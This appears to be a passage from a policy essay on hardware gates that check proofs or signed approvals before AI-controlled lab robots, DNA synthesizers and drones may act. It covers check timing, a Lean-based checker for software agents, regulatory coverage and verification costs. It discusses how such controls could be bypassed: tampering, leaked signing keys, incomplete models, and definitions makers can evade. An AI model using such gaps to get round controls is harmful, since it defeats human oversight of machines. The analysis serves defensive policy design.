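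Cheap chips have been able to check certificates about software for over twenty years, but the properties they checked were all of one modest kind. A type verifier has a limited number of cases to consider, whereas a proof about pump errors and arm positions needs arithmetic and geometry and will usually be longer. A general-purpose checker is also a bigger program than a smart card's verifier, and if it has to load a large library of mathematics, it will need far more memory than a card has. Memory is probably a smaller problem than time, because a robot costing thousands of pounds can include a better chip than a bank card.

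### One millisecond, ten milliseconds and several hours

Suppose a check takes 3 milliseconds, the upper end of Necula and Lee's range. This is only a rough guide, because their filters were tiny and their computer was slow by today's standards, though a cheap controller may not be much faster.

Suppose also that the robot corrects the position of each joint every millisecond. By the time the gate has checked a command, three cycles have gone by. The arm can carry on with a movement that the gate has already approved, but the new proof must then allow for how far the arm may have travelled. If the arm moves at speed v towards the wall of its cabinet, can brake at a rate a, and may have to wait a time t for a verdict, its distance from the wall must be at least

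d = v·t + v²/(2a).

At a speed of 1 metre per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared and a wait of 4 milliseconds (the check plus one cycle), d is 0.004 + 0.1 metres, or 104 millimetres. Only 4 millimetres of that comes from the wait for the gate, and the rest is braking distance.

Finding the proof takes much longer. Ciliberto and colleagues expect software agents to take seconds to prepare each request. Even one second of preparation raises t to about 1 second, so the arm must stay 1.1 metres from the wall, which would leave no room to work in most benchtop cabinets. For a joint loop, it makes more sense to check the motion program when it is loaded. The gate can then test the inequality above on every command, which takes a modern chip a few microseconds and requires no proof.

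An industrial controller reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a repeating cycle. If the cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, a 3-millisecond check uses 30 per cent of it, so short proofs for single commands look feasible, at least if the AI system can prepare them ahead of time. The longest check matters more than the average one, because a single delay may be enough to overfill a tank. Checking time in a system such as Metamath depends on the proof's length, so the gate can limit it by refusing proofs above a certain length before checking them. With 5 milliseconds available, the limit would be about one and two-thirds times the length of a proof that takes 3 milliseconds to check.

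A DNA synthesis run lasts hours. Even if the gate spent ten minutes on a proof before a ten-hour run, the work would take less than 2 per cent longer. Timing is therefore hardly a constraint on machines that carry out a long job from a fixed plan, though it is a serious one on fast machines that continually take new instructions.

### A gate for software agents

The most complete account of a gate that checks every action concerns software. Airlock, by Ciliberto and colleagues, uses Lean, a programming language and proof system. Lean's small proof-checking core determines whether a tool call may run. Ciliberto and colleagues also wrote their definitions and theorems in Lean so that a computer can check the reasoning.

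Proponents of proof checks ask for proofs because a list of permitted actions is hard to get right. A crash is clearly an unsafe state for a self-driving car, but identifying every situation in which braking, accelerating or steering could lead to one is much harder. If the car's planner has to supply a proof, nobody needs to write that list, and the planner may take any action it can prove safe.

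The statement to be proved carries over to the laboratory robot fairly directly. Let C be the rule, i the command, and D the model, where D(i, s, s′) means that state s′ can occur during command i if the command starts in state s. Then, for every state s that fits the latest reading and obeys C, the proof has to establish two things:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one state s′, so the model covers the command.
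- Every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds also obeys C.

After three doses of 50 microlitres with a 2 per cent error, a well holds between 147 and 153 microlitres. The gate cannot determine the exact volume, so the proof has to cover the whole range. A further dose of 46 microlitres could bring the total to as much as 153 + 46 × 1.02 = 199.92, just within the limit of 200. A dose of 47 could bring it to 200.94, so there is no proof that the total would stay within the limit.

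The model must cover the command because a rule about every state in a set is automatically satisfied when the set is empty. If the maker never calibrated the pump for a thick liquid, the model may contain no states for a command that uses one. Without the coverage requirement, the gate would then accept that command.

The states s′ also include those in the middle of the action. This matters for the arm, which might start and finish inside the cabinet but swing outside on the way. It makes little difference for a well, which is fullest at the end of a dose.

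The world may change while the agent writes its proof, so the Airlock keeps running its own control step, which can wait, correct something or end the task safely. This step needs no new proof because its makers have already proved it safe. A request may allow for a certain number of these steps. The proof must then hold for every state the system could have reached in the meantime, and permission lapses if that number is exceeded. In the robot, the term v·t in the formula for the arm would account for this delay.

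Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rule holds at every instant from the start of the contract to its end, whatever the agent requests, even if it is hostile. The theorem holds only if the checker accepts only valid proofs, the Airlock runs as designed, the model includes every state the system can actually reach, and the control step starts within the rule and stays there. To extend the result to the world, they add that the system's records must continue to describe the world accurately, that obeying the rule on those records must be enough for the safety people want, and that the agent must have no other way to act.

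These last conditions are much easier to meet for a passport file than for a plate of wells. The Airlock can hold the file and send it only through tools that record the recipient. A plate sits on a bench, where a technician can add liquid by hand. If a technician adds 40 microlitres to a well holding 150, the well holds 190 but the gate's record still shows 150. A valid proof for a further dose of 46 will then lead to an overflow. A blocked tube or a worn bearing also makes the record wrong. The robot's maker could make the record more reliable, though not certain, by adding a level sensor or locking the cabinet during a run.

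The other gap is that the Airlock measures time in control steps, which have no fixed length, so a machine would also need limits in milliseconds. For a system that might pause unexpectedly, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a permission that expires unless the Airlock renews it. Machines already use a similar device, the watchdog timer, which cuts the power or restarts the controller if a regular signal stops. A gate could renew the motor drive's permission every few milliseconds, so the motor would stop if the gate crashed.

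The theorem also guarantees only safety, not that the agent will get anything done. No general procedure can settle every statement that Lean can express, and an agent may fail to find a proof before its permission lapses. A travel agent's assistant can then try another hotel, but a robot halfway through a delicate experiment may ruin it by waiting, and its owner will be tempted to look for a way around the gate. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to future evaluations to measure whether agents can find the proofs in time.

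### A synthesizer that waits for a signature

Srimokla and Petrie (2026), in *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, describe a design much closer to a gate in a physical product. Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the user's own laboratory, and within a few years they may be able to produce large parts of a viral genome. The design is preliminary. Srimokla and Petrie intend it to stop attackers with moderate resources, such as skilled hobbyists or small teams with a machine shop, and do not claim it would stop a state.

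Before a run, a screening tool compares the requested sequence with a database of hazards, either on the device or through an outside service. This produces a signed record that the sequence passed a particular screen. The record identifies the sequence by a *hash*, a short code computed from it. The device sends the record to a regulator with its identity and a fresh random number that prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. Before signing an approval, the regulator can also ask who the operator is or where the device is. A separate guarantee processor then checks the signature, recomputes the hash from the sequence the machine is about to make, and halts if the two hashes differ.

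During the run, sensors check whether the chemistry matches the approved sequence. Before the machine adds the first base, the guarantee processor fixes a schedule of which reagent should flow through which channel and when. Flow meters and pressure sensors compare each dose with that schedule. An optical instrument can confirm the identity of the reagents at intervals, for example every 10 to 20 bases. Sealed cartridges carry chips that identify them and count their use, and a pressure sensor in the enclosure detects whether someone opens it. If any of these checks fails, the processor stops the run and can destroy the partial product.

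Srimokla and Petrie place the gate so that the pumps, valves, main controller and cartridges all need a valid authorization to operate. Anyone trying to bypass the guarantee processor by replacing it would therefore have to rebuild much of the machine. The processor and the controller also start only approved software and refuse older versions. Srimokla and Petrie acknowledge that the whole authorization mechanism fails without this protection.

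None of this involves a formal proof. The screening tool runs a search and reports the result. The signature establishes that the regulator approved this sequence for this device, but it is just as valid if the regulator approved a dangerous sequence by mistake. The sensors compare measurements with a plan. Mechanically, the design is a gate that checks a signature where Tegmark and Omohundro would have it check a proof.

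A proof checker could still protect against errors or hidden changes in the software that turns the approved sequence into a schedule for pumps and valves. A proof could show that the schedule adds exactly the approved bases in the approved order. The guarantee processor would check the proof once before the run, with hours to spare, and the specification would not have to cover any biology. Assessors could then leave the scheduling software out of the trusted part of the machine. The maker could also prove in advance that the guarantee processor's own program never opens a valve without a valid signature.

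In this design, a machine kept off the internet can store a few approvals, each for one sequence and with an expiry date, and it will not run once they have lapsed. Longer approvals are more convenient but leave a stolen machine usable for longer. If the regulator's signing key leaked, an attacker could approve anything, so a suggested safeguard is to require signatures from several regulators. A gate that checked proofs would not need a signing key for each run, but somebody would still need authority to update the specification, and that person's key would be just as useful to an attacker.

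### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

Even a gate with flawless hardware would prove only what someone had written down. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof covers a system of symbols, not the world. The software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, had formal guarantees against certain coding faults, but they did not cover the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would cut failures from about 50 in every 100 missions to about 40.

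The difficulty is greater for DNA, where nobody has a specification of "harm". Dickson thinks precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require physically simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. Faster theorem-proving by AI doesn't help much, because the model and the specification are missing.

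Dickson also questions whether the installed machine would match the one described in the proof. A proof about a circuit diagram gives a buyer no assurance if the factory wired the board differently, so he expects any guarantee to need intensive physical inspection. That is a bigger problem for a proposal that relies on proof alone than for type approval, which already includes inspecting a specimen, though inspecting the gates could take considerable work.

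Other supporters of formal methods share some of these doubts. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours a portfolio that includes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

Replying to Dickson in an online discussion, Omohundro accepted that nobody can currently tell in general whether a DNA sequence is harmful, and said he wanted much simpler controls. A synthesizer might accept only sequences that a governing body has signed as safe. The proof would then show only that the device obeys this rule. He wanted secure hardware that detects tampering and erases its own keys. Tegmark and Omohundro's original paper had also asked for synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a narrower aim than preventing all harm.

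Omohundro used bridges as his example for physical models. Engineers have equations, tables of material properties and rules about where these apply, and the bridges they build often stand for a very long time. A computer could check a proof that a new design follows all the rules. He agreed that this cannot prevent every physical failure, but thought engineers could calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure. Another participant objected that the rules work because bridge designers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it happen. Omohundro accepted that present engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that future proofs would have to cover every action available to a specified class of adversaries.

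Dickson seems right about harm in general, and Omohundro's reply largely concedes the point for DNA. That concession changes the proposal. If the rule is that the synthesizer makes only signed sequences, the device checks a signature before each run, much as in Srimokla and Petrie's design, and somebody at the maker proves once that the device behaves this way. This may be a good policy, but the AI system no longer proves anything about its own request, and people and their screening tools again have to make the difficult judgement about biology.

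Omohundro's reply is stronger for machines with simpler physics. Engineers can measure an arm's reach and a pump's largest error, then add a margin. The proof is still about a model, as Dickson insists, but its conclusion holds as long as the model errs on the side of safety, for example by allowing for a pump error of 2 per cent when the real error is 1 per cent.

### Which rules a gate could enforce

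Researchers have already applied formal methods to at least one narrow rule about large moving machines. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues analysed ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved the conditions under which its advice is safe, assuming that the aircraft respond as instructed, and found cases where the advice did not meet those conditions. They did this during development, and no aircraft checked a proof in flight, but their work suggests that formal methods can handle a precise rule about distance and movement.

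How likely a gate is to work depends mainly on whether its rule uses quantities the machine can measure. The assessments in the table are judgements, because nobody appears to have tested these rules in a proof-checking machine.

| Rule | What the gate has to know | What a proof would add |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stays below a speed limit | Joint speeds | Little; the gate can compare two numbers |
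| The arm stays inside its cabinet throughout a job | Joint positions, shape of the arm and cabinet, braking distance | Assurance about the whole path, or about a program that reacts to its sensors |
| No well overflows | Starting volumes, doses and the pump's error | Little for a fixed list of doses; more if the program chooses doses as it goes |
| The synthesizer makes only signed sequences | A valid signature, the sequence and the valve schedule | Assurance that the schedule matches the sequence |
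| The DNA product cannot cause harm | Effects on every possible host, in every possible use | Nothing yet, because nobody has a usable specification |
| The drone never hurts anyone | Position and behaviour of everyone nearby, weather and mechanical condition | Nothing yet for the full rule; narrower rules about zones and speed are possible |

The easiest rules in the table hardly need a proof checker. A gate can add up a list of doses or compare a speed with a limit faster than it could read a proof. Proofs are useful when a rule is easy to write down but too slow to test directly, for instance when a program written by an AI system can branch in millions of ways. A legislature that wanted only speed limits and zones could require a fixed safety circuit and leave proofs out of the law, at least at first.

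Narrow rules also let through whatever nobody thought of when writing them. The robot's specification covers full wells and the position of the arm while a vial of virus is open, but not which liquids go into the wells. A program could therefore mix two dangerous chemicals while following every rule, and a correct gate would accept the proof. Somebody who thought of that mixture could add a rule against it, but the machine would then need to know which liquid is in each bottle, and a barcode would be wrong if the person filling the bottle put in a different liquid.

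## Coverage: which machines an approval rule reaches, and when

On the day a gate requirement takes effect, almost every machine already in use lacks a gate. An approval rule changes this only as owners buy new machines, and only for the kinds of machine that the law names. Premise 2 is that dangerous machines fall into product categories that the law can name and stop before sale. How much protection the rule gives depends on how well legislators define those categories and how quickly owners replace their equipment.

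### A formula for coverage

*Coverage* is the share of relevant machines in use that contain a working gate at a given time. A simple formula for it is

C(t) = s × n(t) × q.

The relevant machines are those that somebody could use to do serious harm. The share of these in categories that the law covers is s. Within those categories, n(t) is the share of the stock that was sold after the rule began, t years ago, and q is the share of those newer machines that comply with the rule and have a working gate.

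An example with invented numbers shows how slowly coverage can grow. Suppose the law covers 70 per cent of relevant machines, and 90 per cent of the new ones comply. Every machine lasts 15 years, and owners replace a fifteenth of the stock each year. After five years, owners have replaced a third of the stock, so coverage is 0.7 × 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.21, or 21 per cent. After 15 years they have replaced all of it, and coverage is 63 per cent. It stays there because waiting longer changes neither the share of machines the law covers nor the compliance rate.

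Widening the categories until s was 0.9 would raise coverage only slightly in the early years, from 21 to 27 per cent after five years. Market growth makes more difference. If machines last ten years, those sold in the past five make up half the stock when sales are flat, but about 71 per cent when sales rise by 20 per cent a year. An approval rule would therefore reach a new kind of robot much sooner than it would reach cars.

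The formula counts every machine equally, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a country has 9,900 robot lawn mowers and 100 DNA synthesizers, and the law covers only the mowers. If both kinds count as relevant, s is 0.99, even though the law covers none of the machines that could help someone make a virus. A regulator would do better to calculate coverage separately for each kind of harm, counting only the machines that could contribute to it.

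### How long old machines stay in use

Service lives vary widely. S&P Global Mobility, which analyses vehicle registrations, put the average age of cars and light trucks in the United States at 12.8 years in 2025. If owners replaced cars at a steady rate, the average age would be half the service life, so a car would last about 26 years. That estimate is probably too high, because crashes remove some cars early while others last for decades, and fleets turn over somewhat faster at first.

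The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to securing industrial systems gives a component life of about 10 to 15 years for industrial controllers, against 3 to 5 for office computers. The evidence for laboratory equipment is weaker, and the ten-year figure in the table is a guess. US tax law treats equipment used in research as five-year property for depreciation, but a laboratory can keep using a robot long after that.

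The table keeps s at 0.7 and q at 0.9, so only the service life changes.

| Equipment | Service life | Coverage after 5 years | Coverage after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 26 years (twice the average age) | 12% | 36% |
| Industrial controllers | 10 to 15 years | 21–32% | 63% |
| Laboratory equipment, by tax rules | 5 years | 63% | 63% |
| Laboratory equipment, longer guess | 10 years | 32% | 63% |

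Anyone who expects dangerous AI within five years would find little comfort in the figures for cars and controllers.

A government can reach existing machines sooner by regulating their use as well as their sale. In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration gave owners who wanted to fly in busy airspace until 2020 to fit equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position, even on aircraft already in service. But owners have to register aircraft, and air traffic controllers can notice one that sends no signal. Regulators would have much more trouble finding an old pump in a laboratory cupboard. A gate is also harder to add than a transmitter because it has to sit between a machine's controller and its motors, which for an old robot could mean replacing most of the electronics.

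### Exemptions for factories, vehicles and laboratories

The FCC's ordinary equipment rules exempt many of the machines that most need an approval requirement. Section 15.103 of the federal communications rules, which FindLaw reproduces, exempts digital devices used only in a vehicle, as a control or power system in an industrial plant, or as industrial, commercial or medical test equipment. It also exempts a public utility's control systems in its own dedicated buildings or large rooms, specialized medical devices, and the electronics in appliances such as dishwashers. The operator must switch off an exempt device if the FCC finds it is causing harmful interference.

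These exemptions make sense for radio noise, since a controller in a steel mill is usually too far from any television to interfere with it. A gate rule with the same exemptions would miss cars, factory controllers and many of the controllers that open circuit breakers on the grid. It might also miss a liquid-handling robot sold only for medical tests, though it would probably cover the same robot sold for general research.

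If a manufacturer builds Wi-Fi into an exempt factory controller, the transmitter generally still needs certification, but the control circuit can stay exempt. Under section 15.103, equipment that contains several devices is wholly exempt only if every device qualifies. Otherwise, the devices that do not qualify must comply with the rules that apply to them. A single device loses its exemption altogether if it also performs a function outside the exempt uses.

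Even then, the maker may not have to apply for anything if it buys a certified Wi-Fi module. The FCC is now concerned that some products, such as routers, could avoid its approval process altogether this way. A radio is also a poor trigger for a gate requirement, because a robot that receives commands by cable can do the same damage.

European law has different gaps. The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery specially designed and built for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories. The European Commission's guide to the older directive, which has the same exclusion, limits it to equipment that is built for a particular research project and goes out of use when the project ends. Machines permanently installed for general research are not excluded. A laboratory robot sold from a catalogue therefore falls under the Regulation. A rig that a university builds to assemble viral DNA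 for one project might not, even though it could be more dangerous than anything in the catalogue.

US rules allow for research in another way, by letting a firm import up to 4,000 unauthorized units of a model for testing, product development or checking whether it is suitable for sale. In July 2026 the FCC proposed cutting the limit to 40 for equipment on its security blacklist, after tentatively concluding that 4,000 was unreasonably large. A maker of a specialized product such as a benchtop DNA synthesizer might sell fewer than 4,000 units in a year, so a gate rule with a 4,000-unit allowance could miss most of the market.

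Military machines are largely outside these regimes. The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and European type approval is optional for vehicles built for the armed services. US law allows imports of unauthorized equipment exclusively for the government's use. An approval rule modelled on existing law would leave out armed drones, which are among the clearest cases of machines that could kill people under an AI system's control. Governments might restrain one another's drones by treaty, but that would require a kind of inspection that product approval does not provide.

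### How the FCC blocked new drones, routers, inverters and robots

The FCC's recent security bans use an approval regime to block whole categories of networked machines, so they provide the best available evidence on whether a government can name categories of machine and stop them before sale. The bans are meant to keep out foreign-made products that might permit spying or sabotage or make the country dependent on foreign supplies, and none of them requires a gate.

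The Covered List began in 2021 with products from named companies, such as Huawei. The FCC can add equipment only after Congress, a national security agency or a suitable interagency body determines that it poses an unacceptable risk, and the FCC must then list it. Listed equipment cannot receive a new FCC authorization, which most electronic devices need before import or sale. The FCC's usual exemptions do not apply to listed equipment, so a maker could not avoid the restriction by showing that a product works only in factories.

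In December 2025 the FCC added a whole category of equipment to its Covered List for the first time, listing all drones produced in foreign countries, whichever company made them. The entry also covered critical components such as flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors, according to Mondaq's *The FCC's Covered List*. The FCC later exempted some products, including toy drones and, until 2028, drones with enough American content. In March 2026 it added foreign-made consumer routers, but not routers meant exclusively for industrial, enterprise or military use, as Mondaq's *FCC Revises Guidance on Consumer Grade Routers Added to Covered List* explains.

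The FCC listed power inverters and mobile robots next, on 28 July 2026, one day after a White House-convened body sent it determinations on both products, according to the FCC's notice of that date. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Officials must have spent more than a day preparing the determinations, but once they had a definition, the approval regime could apply it almost immediately.

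The robot entry covers "advanced robotic devices". Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) takes the definition apart. It describes a mechanical mobile device, such as a humanoid or four-legged robot, that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move around on the ground, navigate or avoid obstacles.
- It works away from the person who runs or oversees it, by obeying commands, reacting to its sensors or both.
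- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kilograms), including any ground or docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection capable of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its autonomous movement, perception, data collection or remote operation. The software may run on another computer.

The definition leaves out connected road vehicles, vehicles that run only on rails, uncrewed underwater vehicles, many medical devices and fixed robots for industrial or medical use. It also leaves out drones, which have their own entry.

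The Covered List's entry for foreign-produced advanced robotic devices still covers more than its name suggests. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the FCC has confirmed the entry includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers that meet the conditions. In August the agency added that automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses, may qualify even if they follow predefined paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. A robot generally counts as foreign-produced unless it comes from an American factory and domestic parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components, so even one that an American company assembles in the United States can count as foreign.

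The FCC's original inverter definition, which lasted 23 days, covered connected inverters whether or not they fed the grid. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), expected it to affect everything from home solar systems to data centres, particularly through battery backup. The Department of War (the US defence department) then determined that inverters unable to connect to the grid could cause only local trouble. The FCC's notice of 20 August 2026 narrowed the entry to inverters that work in parallel with a utility and exempted those eligible for a tax credit for domestic manufacturing.

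In the same notice the FCC made part of the definition stricter. The original wording mentioned Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth and "other similar connections", which left it unclear whether cable connections counted. The new wording names Ethernet and covers inverters designed to accept a communications component as well as those that already contain one. Without the second change, a maker might have avoided the rule by selling an inverter with an empty socket and letting the customer plug in the radio. A gate rule would need similar wording to cover machines sold without motors or control boards that the buyer is expected to add.

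### Exemptions and old models

A maker of foreign-produced robots can ask the Department of War for a "conditional approval", which takes a model or a class of robots off the list. Applicants must disclose their owners and the origin of every component and of the software, and submit a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States. They have until 1 January 2028 to apply, according to Morgan Lewis. The required documents deal much more with the supply chain than with what the robot might do.

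The first robot approvals came within about six weeks. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that the department cleared Husqvarna's robotic lawn mowers on 9 September 2026 and warehouse robots from the Indian firm ANSCER on 18 September. Neither approval expires as long as the firm keeps to its manufacturing plan and the products pass updated vetting. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more robot makers by late October, including T-Robotics of South Korea, whose approval covers its entire class of automated guided vehicles. If a gate rule allowed exemptions that broad, each one would reduce s. An official reading about ownership and factories would also have little basis for judging whether a robot was safe without a gate.

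The bans also don't apply to models that the FCC had already approved. According to the agency's July 2026 fact sheet, shops can keep importing and selling these models, and customers can keep using them. Waivers allow certain software updates to these models. A factory abroad can therefore keep making a robot approved in 2025 and sending it to the United States, unless the FCC separately limits that approval.

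Under a gate rule with the same concession, coverage would at first grow much more slowly than the formula gives, because only sales of newly approved models would add to n. If old models' share of sales in the illustrative example fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero over six years, new models would account for only about 2.1 years' worth of sales after five years, and coverage would be about 9 per cent instead of 21. After 15 years it would be 50 per cent instead of 63.

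Trade can fall faster than the law requires. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese civilian drone exports to the United States fell by 60 to 70 per cent year on year after the FCC listed DJI, the largest Chinese maker. Tariffs or fear of further restrictions may have contributed, and a fall in imports does not remove drones that people already own. Still, the drop suggests that the six-year decline in the example could be too slow.

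European vehicle law deals with older models by setting two dates. The EU required speed-assistance systems in newly approved types of car from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024. Makers of older models therefore had two years to add the system or stop selling the car in Europe. An approval rule for AI equipment could do the same, and for machines with short service lives the dates might matter more than the exact wording of the categories.

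Five days before it listed robots and inverters, the FCC proposed bringing more machines under type approval. Every drone, critical drone component and router would need certification, even if it was made in the United States and would normally need only a supplier's declaration or nothing. The agency asked whether to apply the same requirement to categories it lists in future, which could bring in robots and inverters. It evidently had no firm estimate of how many products this would cover, since it also asked whether the number would be 10,000 a year, 100,000 or something else.

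The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (10 November 2026) still counted the same four foreign-made product categories and described permanent rules for previously approved equipment as pending. No final decision on the certification proposal is known. If the FCC adopts the proposal, a security finding about a category will be enough to move ordinary American products from self-declaration to outside approval. That would be a useful precedent for a gate rule, although the certification bodies would check where a drone came from and how its radio works.

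### Four machines under the robot definition

Applying the FCC's wording to particular machines shows that a definition written for one purpose can fail badly at another. Each machine below is a new foreign-made model that weighs more than 2 kilograms and has sensors, suitable software and a fast network connection.

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor falls outside the definition, which requires a mobile device and expressly excludes fixed robots for industrial use. The same arm probably falls inside if the maker mounts it on a wheeled base that finds its own way around the factory, although the arm is equally capable of crushing a person in both versions. Morgan Lewis advises that mobile manufacturing robots may need a separate analysis.

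Whether the rule covers a tractor depends on whether the tractor has a driver. The exclusion for connected vehicles uses a Commerce Department definition that applies to vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it does not obviously exempt a farm tractor. An ordinary tractor is still not covered, because its operator sits in the cab. A driverless tractor that steers by camera and takes instructions over a mobile network appears to meet every condition for coverage. The FCC does not seem to have ruled on tractors, but it would be odd to cover a robot lawn mower and exclude a much larger machine that cuts hay in the same way.

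The liquid-handling robot falls outside the category because the opening words require a mobile device, and the robot stays on its bench. This holds even though its arm avoids obstacles and "obstacle avoidance" is one of the alternatives in the first condition. A benchtop DNA synthesizer falls outside for the same reason, and it doesn't belong in any of the other three categories either.

The definition covers the four-legged robot because it names quadrupeds. It would not cover an American-made copy with the same legs and software if enough of the copy's parts were domestic. A foreign maker might also avoid coverage by fitting a slower radio. Suppose the robot has 12 motors and a remote computer sends each one 100 position commands a second, at 16 bits per command. The link has to carry 12 × 100 × 16 = 19,200 bits per second, less than a tenth of the threshold. Sending video from the robot's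 camera would require more, but a robot that processes the video on board does not have to send it.

Missing the liquid handler hardly matters for the FCC's purpose, because a machine that never leaves its bench is of little use for spying, but it would be a serious omission in a gate rule. Legislators therefore cannot borrow this definition, though they may still be able to write one that names the right machines.

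Drafters would find some machines much easier to define than others. A DNA synthesizer joins bases in an order the user chooses, and a law can describe that unusual function directly. A liquid handler is harder to define. A statute might cover machines that dispense less than a millilitre at a time into multi-well plates under program control. That would exclude aquarium pumps, but also robots that fill separate tubes, and some makers would probably redesign their products to fill tubes instead. A robot arm is harder still, because the same arm can weld cars or handle vials. The law would have to cover nearly all arms or depend on what the buyer says the arm is for.

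### What a chip rule would reach

Chip-level enforcement does not need these definitions. If every new controller chip had to contain a gate, the rule would cover the fixed arm, the tractor, the liquid handler and the four-legged robot once their makers used the new chips, and it would also cover a toaster with a digital timer.

A chip rule would also take effect only gradually, as old machines wear out. Suppose it covers every relevant machine, so that s is 1, q is again 0.9, machines last 15 years, and equipment makers take a year to use up their old chips. After five years, coverage is (4/15) × 0.9, or 24 per cent, only slightly above the 21 per cent for the equipment rule. After 15 years the gap is wider, at 84 per cent against 63. Keeping q at 0.9 favours the chip rule, because the chip supply would be hard to police.

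Repairs could slightly extend a chip rule's reach to old machines. When the control board in an old tractor fails, the replacement may contain a new chip. An approval rule for new tractors would not apply to the repair unless the law said so. However, a new chip in an old machine might not control the power to its motors.

The designer of a controller also cannot write the rule that its gate should enforce, because the same controller could end up in a toaster or a liquid handler. The specification for the toaster could be blank, but for the liquid handler somebody would have to specify that no well may overflow. The law would again have to define a liquid handler to make sure that the right chips received this specification.

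## The work of verifying many types of machine

Premise 4 is that authorities can verify the gate in each type of machine and keep it sound in service. Whether they can verify it depends largely on how many types there are. An authority that can examine one laboratory robot thoroughly may be unable to examine a thousand different ones.

### How large the job is

The *verification burden* is the work and cost of establishing that each approved type has a sound gate and keeps it. In its simplest form it is

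B = N × (A + k × R).

N is the number of types, A is the cost of a first approval, R is the cost of reviewing a later change, and k is the number of such reviews each type needs.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 types of machine need a gate, and each type needs a first approval at €50,000 and four later reviews at €10,000 each. The total would be €90 million, or €90,000 per type. The cost per machine would be higher for types that sell in small numbers. A maker that sells 2,000 robots of one type would pay €45 per robot, while a maker that sells 20 specialized DNA synthesizers would pay €4,500 for each.

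The FCC's system for radio equipment handles far more than 1,000 types. Its certification bodies issued 43,131 certifications in 2025, according to *KL-Certification Ranks First in FCC TCB Data for 2025* (2026) by IB-Lenhardt, a firm that sells certification services. The number of products was smaller, because a device with several functions can receive several grants under one FCC number (In Compliance Magazine). Only 18 bodies issued all these certifications. Assuming 250 working days a year, each body averaged almost ten a day, and the busiest averaged about 22.

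They can work at this speed because a laboratory has already done the measurements, which are much the same for every radio. The measurements are also cheap. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, objected to a proposed American fee of $20,000 per model, saying it far exceeded the full cost of FCC testing and certification for most products. CAICT was arguing against the fee, but its claim suggests that €50,000 for examining a gate would be a large increase for many makers.

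Other industries differ in the number of types and the work per type. A car company sells relatively few models, but each needs dozens of separate approvals. The European Union has roughly 80,000 machinery makers, most of them small. If each had one type that needed a gate, the formula would give €7.2 billion, so legislators would have a strong reason to name only a few categories of machine.

A chip rule would involve fewer firms. The market research company IC Insights estimated that in 2021 five suppliers made 82 per cent of world sales of microcontrollers, the small chips that run most machines. Each of the five sells many families of chip, and many smaller firms share the remaining 18 per cent. An authority that had to examine chip designs would still deal with dozens of applicants, rather than the thousands it might deal with if it had to examine finished machines.

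### Approving the gate once

Much of the €90 million would pay for examining similar gates again and again. Authorities could avoid this by approving the gate as a separate module that any maker may buy and install. Suppose they approve 20 modules at €1 million each, then spend €5,000 per type on checking that the maker has installed the module properly. The burden is

20 × €1,000,000 + 1,000 × €5,000 = €25 million.

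This leaves out the four later reviews, which is reasonable only if the gate itself checks new software. If an assessor still has to review every change, the reviews add €40 million, bringing the total to €65 million. With fewer than about 235 types, 20 modules would also cost more than examining every machine separately.

The FCC already approves radio transmitters in this way. A Wi-Fi module is a small circuit board that a manufacturer builds into a larger product, such as the laboratory robot. To approve the module by itself, a certification body needs evidence that the surrounding product will not change how the radio behaves. The module must have its own shielding, regulate its own power supply and buffer its data inputs, so that the product's controller cannot make it transmit outside the limits. It must also pass its tests outside any product and use only the types of antenna its approval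 covers. If a module fails some of these conditions, the body can still approve it for particular products or uses. The robot's maker follows the installation instructions, shows the module's FCC number on the robot and remains responsible for the finished machine.

Most of these conditions have a natural counterpart in a gate. A gate needs an enclosure that resists tampering, a power supply that cannot leave it half working, and inputs that a malformed program cannot use to crash the proof checker. But a radio does nearly the same thing in every product, whereas a gate is useful only if it controls the particular machine around it. An integration check would still have to establish that:

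- every motor, pump and valve gets its power or commands through the gate, with no second supply and no service socket that bypasses it;
- the gate contains the right specification for this kind of machine;
- the model of the machine is accurate, so that a pump the maker describes as accurate to 2 per cent really is;
- the sensors measure what the specification mentions, and the gate can tell when one has failed;
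- the machine is safe when the gate refuses a command, including halfway through a job.

An engineer might do all this for a simple liquid handler in five days, which would cost €5,000 at €1,000 a day. A mobile robot with 30 motors and a battery would probably take much longer. Even so, modules remain cheaper as long as the integration check costs less than €70,000 per type.

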